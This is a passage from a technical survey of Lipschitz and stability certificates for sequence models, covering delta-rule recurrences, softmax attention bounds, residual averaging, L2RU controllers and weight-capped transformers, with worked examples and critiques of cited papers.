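| RWKV-7 | diag(w) − κ(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ | no | none when a varies |
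| GDN-2 | D(I − (b ⊙ k)kᵀ) | no | none unless decay outweighs the stretch |

Two other designs need a different type of claim. *MDN* (2026) adds momentum to the delta rule, which couples S to a second matrix, and analyses the eigenvalues of the combined transition. With β, the gate and the step size all at 1 and momentum at 0.9, the eigenvalues along the key have magnitude 0.95, but one step can stretch the combined state by a factor of 1.5, so a certificate for varying tokens would have to bound products of these transitions. *Q-Delta* (2026) proves that a mixture of key and query prediction errors shrinks geometrically to a bounded level, under conditions that the paper checks empirically. Those checks support stability on similar data but don't establish it for every input.

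### What the constraints cost in expressive power

Forgetting at a guaranteed rate limits recall. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh hid a passkey in repetitive text and tested whether models with 1.3 billion parameters could retrieve it. At 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet found it in 98.8 per cent of cases, Gated DeltaNet in 91.8 and Mamba-2 in 30.4. When they hid a number among real essays, which give the model more to store, DeltaNet did worst because it has no gate to clear old content. At 4,000 tokens it scored 18.6 per cent, against 56.2 for Mamba-2 and 92.2 for Gated DeltaNet. A gate does little harm to recall here if the model can keep it close to 1 when needed, but the model cannot do this under a certificate with a useful decay rate.

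Restricting the sign of the eigenvalues also limits which tasks a model can solve. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks in which a model must track a changing state, such as determining whether a bit string contains an odd number of ones (parity). It proves that no linear recurrent network with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every length if all its transitions have only real, non-negative eigenvalues. This is because the correct answer keeps alternating during a long run of ones, while each layer's state settles or diverges in one direction.

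One negative eigenvalue is enough for parity. If the state h starts at 0, and each input of 1 changes h to 1 − h while each input of 0 leaves it unchanged, then h alternates between 0 and 1 with each input of 1. In DeltaNet, doubling β to the range from 0 to 2 gives the required factor of −1, and the layer remains non-expansive. So the usual sigmoid range rules out parity, but stability does not require that range.

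In the experiments, models were trained on up to 40 symbols and tested on up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the wider eigenvalue range raised DeltaNet's best score from 0.02 to 1.00 on parity and from 0.31 to 0.97 on modular arithmetic without brackets. Mamba also solved parity but reached only 0.24 on the arithmetic. Counting modulo 3 requires transition matrices whose products have complex eigenvalues. Real diagonal matrices can't produce these, but two reflections about different directions can, because their product is a rotation.

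The wider range did not destabilise language-model training at up to 1.3 billion parameters. Validation perplexity was slightly worse, but DeltaNet's perplexity on code and mathematics improved. However, Peng and colleagues allow only part of the negative range in their pretrained models because they observed training instabilities.

A guaranteed rate of forgetting conflicts with parity. Two parity states that start at 0 and 1 must stay distinct whatever input follows, but a contracting layer brings them together until finite precision can't separate them. Normalising the output can keep them distinguishable for longer. If the states in two runs are 0.9^t and −0.9^t, the gap between them shrinks exponentially, but dividing each by its absolute value gives 1 and −1. A certificate that the state forgets therefore guarantees little about the block's output unless it also accounts for the normalisation.

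Non-expansive layers can compute parity, but requiring non-expansiveness can increase the number of layers a model needs. Grazzi and colleagues prove that products of delta-rule transitions with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check. Their construction may need a number of layers exponential in the number of those states. The RWKV-7 paper gives a construction with four layers, though with very large lookup tables. It uses a transition that copies one coordinate over another, which a non-expansive layer can't do because turning (1, 0) into (1, 1) stretches the state by a factor of √2.

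The RWKV-7 construction also requires twice the erasing strength of the released models. Peng and colleagues propose to compensate by halving the decays as well and using the output normalisation to restore the scale. The released layers can't implement this version exactly, because it needs decays of 0.5 and their minimum is 0.545.

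## Certifying softmax attention

Softmax attention has no finite state to track from token to token in a proof, so its certificates bound the map from tokens to outputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every standard layer of feed-forward networks except attention has a finite Lipschitz constant.

### Three tokens with no common constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Three scalar tokens are enough to see why. Let the tokens be x, s and −s, and set every weight to 1, so that each token is its own query, key and value. The output at the first token is

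y(x) = (x e^{x²} + s e^{sx} − s e^{−sx}) / (e^{x²} + e^{sx} + e^{−sx}).

At x = 0 all three scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 1/3, and the output is 0. The derivative at that point is

dy/dx = 1/3 + 2s²/3,

which is 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100. Since s can be as large as we like, no constant covers all inputs. Under a causal mask the same example works if x comes last.

The output stays between −s and s because it is an average of the tokens, but it changes very abruptly near x = 0. With s = 100, moving x from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 0 to 57.5, and at x = 0.05 the output is 99.3.

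The general proof uses the same argument. A token at zero has a score of 0 with every other token, so its attention is uniform, and the derivative of its output contains the variance of the other tokens. Kim and his co-authors show that the result also holds in every p-norm, for several heads, and with bias terms added to the queries and keys.

Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 however many scores there are, so it is not the obstacle to certifying attention. If p is the vector of attention weights, the derivative of softmax is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose largest singular value is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that 1/2 is the exact constant, correcting earlier papers that gave it as 1.

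The growth comes from the products before and after softmax. In the example, moving x from 0 to δ changes its scores with the other two tokens by sδ and −sδ. Softmax turns these into weight changes of sδ/3 and −sδ/3, which multiply the values s and −s, so the output change has one factor of s from the key and another from the value. The selective layer with B_t = u_t had no global gain for much the same reason.

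### Tokens in a ball

Normalisation keeps the tokens that enter attention within some radius R, so a bound over a ball is usually what one needs. Let A be the matrix for which x_iᵀAx_j is the score between tokens x_i and x_j, including the usual division by √d, and let W_V be the value matrix. No score can then exceed

Z = ‖A‖R²

in size. In the scalar example Z is s².

Suppose that every token moves by at most a small distance δ. The values move by at most ‖W_V‖δ, and with fixed weights their average would too. The changed query alters each score by at most ‖A‖Rδ, and so does each changed key. A change in the scores shifts the average by the covariance between the score changes and the values, taken under the attention weights. That covariance is at most the largest score change times ‖W_V‖R. Adding everything up gives

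largest output change ≤ ‖W_V‖(1 + 2Z) δ.

The inequality follows from an intermediate step in a proof in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023). The inequality does not contain the sequence length, so softmax attention over bounded tokens has a finite incremental gain in the largest-token norm, with or without a causal mask.

For the worst weights, this gain is also at most twice the true gain. With one scalar token at 0 and many others split evenly between s and −s, moving every token by δ moves the output at the zero token by almost (1 + s²)δ, while the bound is (1 + 2s²)δ.

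The energy norm brings the sequence length back in. For causal attention over n tokens, Castin and her co-authors bound the Lipschitz constant in that norm by

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(Z²(n + 1) + n).

(Their theorem for attention without a mask has 4n + 1 in place of n + 1, but the proof in their appendix also gives n + 1.) Some inputs do produce the √n growth. They construct inputs in which one token points along an eigenvector of A and all the others are identical, arranged so that every other token attends almost entirely to the first. Moving the first token by δ then moves nearly all n outputs by at least δ each, so the full output changes by about √n δ in the energy norm. This works for any length up to about e^{2γR²}, where γ is computed from the eigenvalues of A and is at most ‖A‖.

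At moderate lengths, their worst-case inputs guarantee a constant of about √n, without the factor Z. Other inputs, such as the three-token example, reach growth proportional to R² but lack the factor √n. Their worst-case inputs guarantee both factors together only when n is exponential in R².

### What the bounds come to in a real model

Castin and colleagues measured γR² in BERT and GPT-2, two early Transformer language models, and found values on the order of 100 to 1,000. The token vectors entering the BERT layers they studied had average lengths of 15.5 and 21.5. Since γ is at most ‖A‖, a Z of 100 is at the low end for such models. With ‖W_V‖ = 1, the bounds for one head are then as follows.

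| Bound at Z = 100 | 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, largest-token norm | 201 | 201 |
| Upper bound, energy norm | 1,741 | 54,800 |
| Reached by constructed inputs, energy norm | 9.9 | 316 |
| Upper bound independent of length, energy-type norm | 2 × 10⁸⁹ | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

Two outputs can be at most 2‖W_V‖R apart, because both are averages of values of length at most ‖W_V‖R. A gain of 201 gives a tighter bound than this only for changes below about 1 per cent of a token's maximum length. With Z = 1,000 the limit is about 0.1 per cent. The bound for a layer with several heads is the sum of the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix. BERT has 12 heads in every layer, so each layer's sum has 12 terms.

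Ordinary text is milder than the constructed inputs. Castin and colleagues computed the exact local constant of whole attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. The constant grew roughly like n^{1/4} in BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, but sometimes faster than √n in the pretrained GPT-2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because R was not constant in the pretrained model. Its learned position vectors made the lengths of the token vectors change with the sequence. Since the measurements stop at 100 tokens, they are weak evidence about a context of 100,000.

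The last row of the table uses a different way of comparing inputs. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) treats a text as a distribution of tokens and measures the distance between two texts by how far the tokens must move on average to turn one distribution into the other (the 1-Wasserstein distance). This works even for texts of different lengths. The paper's bound on a compact set is proportional to the exponentiated score's slope divided by its smallest value. For dot-product scores in a ball, this ratio contains the factor e^{2Z}. Castin and colleagues state a similar bound, ‖W_V‖(1 + 3Z)e^{2Z}, for a distance based on squared movements.

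At Z = 100, this bound improves on the √n bound only for texts of more than 10¹⁷⁴ tokens. Castin and colleagues show that any bound of this type must grow exponentially in R², because it has to cover texts of every length, including extremely long ones in which all the other tokens still attend to a single token.

Vuckovic and colleagues suggest that smoothness might explain why some language models give the same completion for "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of". The bound gives this hypothesis little support, because a constant this large would allow the two prompts to have completely different representations.

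### Bounds that use the actual attention weights

The bounds so far assume the worst possible weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the weights at a given input instead. Let X be the matrix of tokens, P the matrix of attention weights, and m_i the largest singular value of the softmax derivative for row i of P. Their bound on the local constant in the energy norm is

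‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ max_i m_i).

They also prove that m_i is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row. If one token has 99 per cent of the weight and another has the rest, this bound is 0.02. If 196 tokens share the weight equally, it is 0.005. The maximum of 1/2 occurs when two tokens each have half the weight. Attention is therefore most sensitive in that case, and least sensitive when nearly all the weight is on one token or it is spread thinly over many.

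In the three-token example with s = 10, the bound is 134, twice the true value of 67, while the ball bound in the energy norm is 346. Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on 5,000 images with ViT-L, a large image classifier that splits each image into 196 patches, and found it tighter than all earlier bounds across heads and layers. Their estimate of m_i was on average within 3.5 per cent of the exact value, whereas an earlier estimate was off by 85 per cent.

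The new bound can be looser than the one from Castin and colleagues, which grows as √n. ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², so a single position whose attention is split between two tokens can make the new bound grow in proportion to n. Because the formula takes the maximum over rows, that one position sets the value for the whole head.

A more serious limitation is that the formula gives the derivative at only one point. In the three-token example with s = 100, the derivative is 6,667 at x = 0 but only 0.46 at x = 0.1, because the token s already has almost all the weight there. If the recorded input is x = 0.1, a certificate for changes of up to 0.1 would have to use the larger number, which can't be seen from the derivative at that input.

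A certificate that covers a whole neighbourhood needs a bound on how much the attention weights can change within it. If every score changes by at most η, each weight changes by a factor between e^{−2η} and e^{2η}. Changing the length or direction of the tokens by 0.5 per cent can change a score by about 2Z × 0.005. At Z = 100 this is 1, so a weight can change by a factor of up to e² ≈ 7.4. Local certificates for such a head are informative only when the tokens change by much less than 0.5 per cent.

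Yudin and colleagues also turned their estimate of m_i into a training penalty called JaSMin, which they tested on an image classifier for the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Under a gradient attack that can change each pixel value by up to 2/255, the penalty raised accuracy from 27.5 to 32.6 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1 to 88.8. A variant of the penalty kept clean accuracy at 91.1 and reached 30.3 under attack. The weights evidently matter for robustness, but the penalty does not certify it, and under a stronger set of attacks the best version's accuracy was only 3.6 per cent. The variant doesn't work directly with a causal mask, because the first few positions attend to too few tokens for its formula.

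### Why attention does not contract

Attention starts with an empty memory, so the nearest equivalent of contraction compares two runs that differ in an early token and agree on every later one. Within a single layer, the stored key and value of that early token never change, so the difference between the two memories stays the same size, as in a running sum, while each new token adds another key and value.

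Looking only at the stored gap's effect on the output is not enough, because that effect can come back at any time. Suppose the first key is 10 and the next 1,000 keys are 0. A query of −1 gives the first token a weight of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, so it has almost no effect on the output. If the next query is 1, the same token gets a weight of 95.7 per cent. In a contracting layer, by contrast, a gap that has shrunk this far stays small under any later shared inputs. Because an old token's weight can grow again, the formal recurrence for softmax attention can have a factor above 1 on its old state.

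An early token can also keep most of the weight over a very long sequence. If its score is 20 higher than all the others, it still has 99.8 per cent of the weight after a million tokens, and its weight falls to half only after about 485 million. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, trained models often put a large share of the weight on a few tokens, called attention sinks.

For bounded tokens there is a limit to this. Any one of t tokens has a weight of at most

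1/(1 + (t − 1)e^{−2Z}),

which eventually falls like 1/t. For a fixed query, the result of Vuckovic and colleagues similarly limits the effect of replacing one of n tokens to a constant divided by n. In both cases, though, the decline starts only after a number of tokens comparable to e^{2Z}, which is about 10⁸⁷ for Z = 100. And the weight can never fall exponentially, since it is always at least 1/(1 + (t − 1)e^{2Z}). Bounded scores therefore rule out the kind of forgetting that a selective layer with a floor provides.

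In a recorded run one can do much better. The derivative of output i with respect to an earlier token j has norm at most

‖W_V‖ P_ij (1 + 2Z),

where P_ij is the weight that position i gave to token j. This follows from the formula that Castin and colleagues derive for the derivative of masked attention. With Z = 100 and ‖W_V‖ = 1, a token with a weight of one in a million has a local influence of at most 0.0002. The guarantee applies to small changes in that run and that layer. It does not cover what a later query might retrieve.

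*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that a given transformer can learn only a limited total amount of information from a prompt, however long the prompt is. The result covers causal attention, and the limit depends on the model's weights and the size of its tokens. It bounds how much the model retains but not for how long, so a fact from the first sentence could still decide an answer at any distance.

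Changing the design can restore forgetting. A layer that attends only to the last w tokens ignores everything older. Subtracting c from a token's score for each position of distance also works, because a token ℓ positions back then has a weight of at most e^{2Z − cℓ}. At Z = 100 and c = 0.1, this bound guarantees nothing for the first 2,000 positions, but it decays exponentially after that. Both designs lose the ability to retrieve any token at any distance, which is the main reason to use attention.

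### Scores based on squared distance

Kim and colleagues propose a different repair, which makes the response to changed inputs finite even for unbounded tokens. Their score is

−‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖²/√d,

with the same matrix W for queries and keys. A token now always has its highest possible score with itself, and distant tokens lose weight exponentially. In the three-token example with W = 1, the derivative at x = 0 becomes

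(1 + 4s²e^{−s²}) / (1 + 2e^{−s²}),

which is never above 1.65. At s = 10 it is practically 1, where dot-product attention has 67.

Kim and colleagues prove that the layer has no global Lipschitz constant if queries and keys use separate matrices. A token's query can then lie far from its own key, so two other tokens that are far apart can again split most of its attention equally. The paper's proof for the shared matrix requires an extra multiplication by WWᵀ/√d in each head.

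The resulting bound depends only slightly on length. In the sup-norm it grows a little more slowly than log n. For one scalar head with unit weights it is

4φ⁻¹(n − 1) + 1, where φ(x) = x e^{x+1},

which gives 11.5 at 100 tokens and 34.5 at 100,000. The logarithm appears because n tokens at distance r have a combined weight of about n e^{−r²} relative to the token itself, so they can compete with it as long as r² is below log n. In the energy norm the bound has an additional factor of √n.

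Kim and colleagues tested the sup-norm bound by gradient ascent on the scalar layer, with 50 random starts and lengths from 100 to 1,000. The largest sensitivities they found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound but stayed below it, so the bound's logarithmic growth is probably right and its constant may be too large.

Vuckovic and colleagues use their distance between token distributions to obtain a bound for the score −‖x_i − x_j‖² that grows only like √(log n) with the number of tokens n. The bound grows faster with the token dimension d, roughly as d^{3/2}. For d = 64 and unit weights, it is about 3,300 at 100 tokens and 4,400 at 100,000.

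To measure the drop in accuracy, Kim and colleagues trained character-level language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table gives the best test loss (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) for models trained with a fixed learning rate. For the last row, they divided each attention layer by its certified sup-norm bound.

| Attention | 2 layers | 6 layers | 10 layers | Best result |
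|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.021 | 1.025 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| Squared distance, shared matrix | 1.168 | 1.023 | 1.019 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| The same, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.103 | 1.072 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

Using the squared distance barely reduced performance, and sharing the matrix reduced it slightly. Dividing by the bound reduced it much more in shallow models, and such models needed 16 layers to come close to the performance of dot-product models with 8. But dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers at a fixed learning rate, whereas both alternatives trained stably with 18, the most that fitted on one processor. These models are small by today's standards, so the differences may not carry over to large ones.

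### Cosine scores and query-key normalisation

A cosine score divides the query and the key by their lengths before taking their dot product, then multiplies the result by a factor τ, so every score lies between −τ and τ whatever the size of the tokens. LipsFormer, a transformer trained under a Lipschitz bound, uses cosine scores.

Normalising queries and keys in a standard attention layer leads to nearly the same thing. RMS normalisation gives each of them a length of about √d, so their dot product lies between −d and d. The usual division by √d leaves a cosine score with τ = √d, or 8 for a head with 64 dimensions. Dividing by d gives τ = 1. (Learned scales in the normalisation change τ accordingly.)

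Bounded scores do not make attention Lipschitz on their own. The direction of a short query changes greatly when the query moves a little, just as with normalised keys in a delta-rule layer. Suppose the layer divides by √(q² + ε) to avoid dividing by zero. The derivative in the three-token example is then about

1/3 + 2τs/(3√ε).

With τ = 1, s = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is about 2,100, far worse than the 67 for the ordinary dot product. Because the values remain unbounded, it also still grows with s, though only linearly.

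The position improves once the tokens lie within radius R and every raw query and key has a length of at least r. The gain in the largest-token norm is then at most

‖W_V‖ (1 + τR(‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖)/r),

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The derivation is the same as for the dot product, with a different limit on the score changes. The sequence length again drops out, and returns as a factor of √n in the energy norm. Moving from the usual scaling to 1/d reduces the part that comes from the scores by a factor of √d.

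This limits how sharply a head can attend. No token's weight can exceed another's by a factor of more than e^{2τ}, which is 7.4 for τ = 1. Among 1,000 tokens, a head with 1/d scaling can put at most 0.73 per cent of its weight on any one of them, so it can average over tokens but hardly retrieve one. Putting 90 per cent on one token out of 100,000 requires a τ of at least 6.9. To find a single token in a long text, a head needs τ to grow with the logarithm of the length, and the bound on its gain grows with τ.

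| Score | Finite gain for all inputs? | Growth with length, sup or largest-token norm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | no, only for bounded tokens | none for bounded tokens | the baseline |
| Squared distance, shared matrix | yes | about log n | small in Kim and colleagues' test, larger after dividing by the bound |
| Cosine with factor τ | only with bounded values and no very short queries or keys | none under those conditions | weights differ by a factor of at most e^{2τ} |
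| Query-key normalisation with 1/d | as for cosine | as for cosine | weights differ by a factor of at most 7.4 |

None of these scores makes attention forget exponentially. Squared distance measures how much two tokens differ, not how far apart they are in the text, so an exact copy of the current token gets the same weight whether it is one position back or a million. With τ = 1, cosine scores at least ensure that any single token's weight falls like 1/t from the start, but they also impose the retrieval limit above.

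## Building a bound into the model and carrying it through depth

Language models stack dozens of layers, so a bound for one layer is useful only with a rule for combining it with the others. When one layer feeds the next, their Lipschitz constants multiply. When a model adds the outputs of two parallel paths, the constants add. Both rules are always valid, but Brau and colleagues warn that the product over a whole network is usually far too pessimistic. A designer can also give every layer constant 1, so that by the product rule the network has constant 1 at any depth.

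### Residual connections

Nearly all deep sequence models use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output to give x + block(x). The direct path has Lipschitz constant 1, so if the block has constant L, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + L. These bounds multiply across blocks, so twelve blocks with constant 3 give a bound of 4¹², or about 17 million, and twelve with constant 1 give 2¹² = 4,096. Some blocks reach these bounds, such as those that multiply their input by 3 or by 1.

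Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replace the sum with an average, an idea they take from Large and colleagues (2024). In a model with N residual connections, each one computes

(1 − 1/N) x + block(x)/N,

which has a constant of at most 1 + (L − 1)/N. With N = 12 and L = 3, the bound for the whole stack is (7/6)¹², about 6.4, and it stays below e² ≈ 7.4 however many blocks there are. With L = 1 it is exactly 1 at any depth.

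The improvement comes from weaker blocks. The averaged layer equals (1 − 1/N)(x + block(x)/(N − 1)). For N = 12, this is an ordinary residual layer with the block's output divided by 11, up to an overall scale. If the task requires stronger blocks, training can enlarge their weights, and then the bound grows again.

The sum rule can also overstate the constant badly. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use residual layers of the form

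x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with τ at most 2/‖W‖².

At the largest permitted τ, the sum rule gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but the true constant is 1. ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so the layer's derivative is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. All eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix lie between −1 and 1. For twelve such layers, the general rules give a bound of 3¹² = 531,441, while the constant is still at most 1. The bounds are too large because the sum rule ignores signs, and so misses that the block subtracts from the direct path.

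### The condition that attention adds

The figure of 6.4 assumes that every block has constant 3 for the vectors it actually receives. An attention block satisfies this only if those vectors are small enough. Newhouse and his co-authors measure a vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its dimension, and a sequence by the largest RMS norm of any token. They divide the attention scores by d instead of √d, and prove that the output then changes by at most

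max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

times the combined change in queries, keys and values. If none of these exceeds norm 1, the constant is 1. Since one input feeds all three, the block also divides its output by 3.

If the token embeddings and all weight matrices have norm at most 1, the activations also have norm at most 1 at every layer, because no block can output a vector of norm above 1 and averaging two vectors of norm at most 1 cannot produce a larger norm. The whole stack then has Lipschitz constant 1 at any depth. With larger weights, the activations may grow from layer to layer, and the attention constant grows with the square of their norm, reaching 100 at norm 10. Layer normalisation would reset the norms, but it greatly magnifies small changes at some inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues remove it.

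### State-space layers with a prescribed gain

Fixed linear state-space layers allow a sharper approach, because the bounded real lemma determines their L2 gain exactly. L2RU, the architecture of Massai and colleagues, rests on a *free parametrisation*: a formula that turns any set of trainable numbers into matrices that satisfy the lemma. A scalar example shows the idea. The layer h_t = a h_{t−1} + b u_t with output c h_t has gain |bc|/(1 − |a|). To keep the gain below γ, set

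a = tanh(p) and bc = γ(1 − |a|) tanh(q).

Every choice of p and q satisfies the bound, so ordinary gradient descent can train them without projections or checks.

The matrix case has two versions. The first covers almost every system that meets the bound and has equal state, input and output dimensions. Its transition matrix is dense, so the model has to compute the states one after another. The second has a complex diagonal transition, which permits fast parallel computation. It derives the lemma's matrix P from the transition by a fixed formula, then shrinks the input and readout matrices until the inequality holds. A different P might have permitted larger matrices, so this version excludes some systems that meet the bound.

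A full L2RU model adds a nonlinear function to each linear core and surrounds both with a residual connection. If the core has gain γ_i and the function has Lipschitz constant ζ_i, the layer has gain at most 1 + γ_iζ_i. The model divides its final linear map by the product of these layer bounds, so the prescribed bound holds at any depth. But the product can be much larger than the layers' actual combined gain. If γ_iζ_i is 3 in each of twelve layers, the final map is divided by 4^12, or about 17 million, even if the layers never amplify a signal that much. Training can reduce this shrinkage by adjusting each γ_i and ζ_i.

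The prescribed bound is an ordinary L2 gain, but in this architecture it also bounds the incremental gain, because the cores are linear and the other functions have known Lipschitz constants.

### The small-gain theorem and a learned controller

A controller with a prescribed gain can come with a stability guarantee for the whole feedback loop. Let u be the commands that a controller sends to a physical system, which engineers call the plant, and let y be the plant's measured output. Suppose that, in the energy norm,

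‖y‖ ≤ γ₁‖u‖ + β₁ and ‖u‖ ≤ γ₂‖y‖ + β₂,

where β₁ and β₂ depend on the starting states. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

‖y‖ ≤ (β₁ + γ₁β₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂)

as long as γ₁γ₂ is below 1. This is the small-gain theorem. It requires the loop to have a unique solution for each starting state, and it guarantees that both signals have finite total energy and therefore die out.

Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, apply the theorem to simulated wheeled robots. They calculate a gain of 18.573 for a robot and train a three-layer L2RU controller with a gain bound of about 1/18.57. The training objective rewarded reaching the goal and penalised coming near obstacles or other robots. Because the bound holds for all parameter values, the stability guarantee would hold throughout training,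 whatever the objective. Four robots reached their goals without colliding. The theorem covers only stability, so the evidence that the robots avoid collisions comes from the simulation.

The guarantee also needs a proven upper bound on the plant's gain, but as Zakwan and colleagues point out, simulations of an unknown plant give only lower bounds. Their own robot model, as printed, has no finite L2 gain. Each velocity command adds to the position, so one brief command permanently displaces the robot. The position then contributes the same energy at every later step, and the total is infinite. The figure of 18.573 might hold for a robot with an inner controller that brings it back to rest at the origin, and the guarantee depends on an assumption like this.

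### What blocks the construction for selective layers

The bounded real lemma applies to fixed matrices, whereas a selective layer computes new ones from each token. A selective layer may also have no gain that holds for all inputs, as in the earlier example whose output tends to u³. Smaller weights reduce that output, but it still grows cubically.

One option is to restrict the inputs to a bounded set. In a feedback loop, the controller's inputs come from the plant, so the proof must also show that the loop keeps them in the set. Another option would be to copy L2RU's last step and divide a block's output by its certified slope. For the first block of Humphries and Midgley's order-book model with bounded timescales, that would mean dividing by 9.34 million, which would leave almost no output.

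In the predictive controller of Cevaal and colleagues, an optimiser uses a Mamba network at each moment to predict the effects of possible commands, then chooses the best sequence. In simulation, the controller stabilised a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, from 100 random starting points, though one run oscillated more strongly before settling. It also followed reference signals on a physical laboratory device.

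Cevaal and colleagues do not prove that this loop is stable. They point to an existing theorem that would establish exponential stability if the plant and the predictor were both Lipschitz and the prediction errors satisfied a proportional bound. They outline how to derive a local Lipschitz constant for the predictor but do not calculate one. They do not establish the error bound either, so their only evidence for stability is the runs they tried.

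### Capping the weights of a transformer

Newhouse and colleagues wanted to set a transformer's Lipschitz bound before training and enforce it throughout, which requires a limit on every weight matrix. Their method relies on the optimiser Muon, which keeps each update's spectral norm (the most it can stretch a vector) at or below the learning rate η. The more common optimiser AdamW gives no such limit.

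With Muon, even ordinary weight decay becomes a hard cap. If the decay strength is λ, a training step takes a matrix of norm w to a norm of at most

(1 − λη)w + η.

This is no larger than w once w reaches 1/λ, so a decay strength of 0.1 caps the norm at 10. The paper compares this with several more direct methods:

- *Spectral normalisation* rescales the whole matrix by its largest singular value, which also shrinks directions that were within the limit.
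- The *spectral soft cap* applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all singular values at once. This hardly changes small values, and a formula sets α just large enough to cancel the most that one Muon step can add.
- The *spectral hammer* resets only the largest singular value. It works fairly well with AdamW but guarantees nothing, because several singular values can grow in the same step.

In about 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, training with Muon gave lower loss than training with AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound. Two small CIFAR-10 classifiers had the same accuracy on clean images, about 45 per cent, although one had a bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of 7,619, about 500 times larger. The classifier with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as adversarial attacks grew stronger.

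The transformers use averaged residual connections and attention scores divided by d. Their feed-forward blocks use GELU, a smooth activation function, divided by its largest slope, 1.1289. Newhouse and colleagues calculate the Lipschitz bound in two steps.

1. They bound the size of the activations at every depth. The embeddings start at norm 1 or less. An attention block can multiply the norm by at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices, before the division by 3. A feed-forward block can multiply it by at most the product of its two matrix norms, divided by 1.1289. Averaging with the direct path then gives the limit for the next block.
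2. They bound the Lipschitz constant, starting again from the first layer. Each residual connection multiplies the running bound by (1 − α) + αL, where α is the weight of the block in the average and L is the block's constant. For attention, L depends on the activation limits from the first step.

The second step mistakenly divides by 1.1289 again in the formula for the feed-forward block's constant, although the rescaled GELU already has a slope of at most 1. With 12 such blocks, correcting this raises the bound by at most a factor of 4.3, and by about 6 per cent if all weights have norm 1. Spectral normalisation also used only two iterations to estimate each weight norm, and the final norms were about 10 per cent above their caps. A certificate should therefore use reliable upper bounds on the norms of the final weights instead of the intended caps.

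### Results at two sizes

The first test, a character-level model of Shakespeare's plays with 2 million parameters and three pairs of attention and feed-forward blocks, showed that a model of this size can perform well with a small bound. With a bound below 2, it reached 60 per cent accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29. A larger published baseline with no bound had a loss of 1.47, though it used AdamW and may not have been well tuned. The best loss in the sweep was 1.20, from a model with a bound of about 6.

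The second test used a 145-million-parameter model, internet text and a baseline that its developers had tuned for fast training. The table also includes LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer that Newhouse and colleagues re-implemented for this task.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Certified bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
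| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none during training | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a meaningful limit on sensitivity. However, the capped models trained stably without layer normalisation or the other usual safeguards, while the same architecture without caps diverged.

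LipsFormer takes a similar approach with different components. It combines cosine attention scores with a layer normalisation that only subtracts the mean and a small learned scale on each residual block. It normalises its weight matrices at the start but does not constrain them during training. According to Newhouse and colleagues, the official code also sets the constant ε in its cosine attention to 0, which may make a finite bound impossible. They used 10⁻⁶ instead. The published formula for one attention layer therefore contains the factor 1/√ε = 1,000, and with their settings its largest term is 390 million times the norm of the key matrix. Multiplying such factors over the layers gives the bound of 10¹³⁰. The accuracy of 30.1 per cent is less informative, since LipsFormer was designed for images and the re-implementation kept some of its original training choices, such as randomly skipping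 half of the residual blocks.

### Where the 264 powers of ten come from

A calculation from the published recipe roughly reproduces the largest bound. It assumes 12 attention and 12 feed-forward blocks, with every weight matrix at its cap of 16. An attention block can then multiply the norm of its input by 16²/3, or about 85, and a feed-forward block by 16²/1.1289, or about 227. After averaging with the direct path, each pair of blocks can multiply the activation norm by about 47. Over 12 pairs, the bound on the activation norm reaches about 10²⁰.

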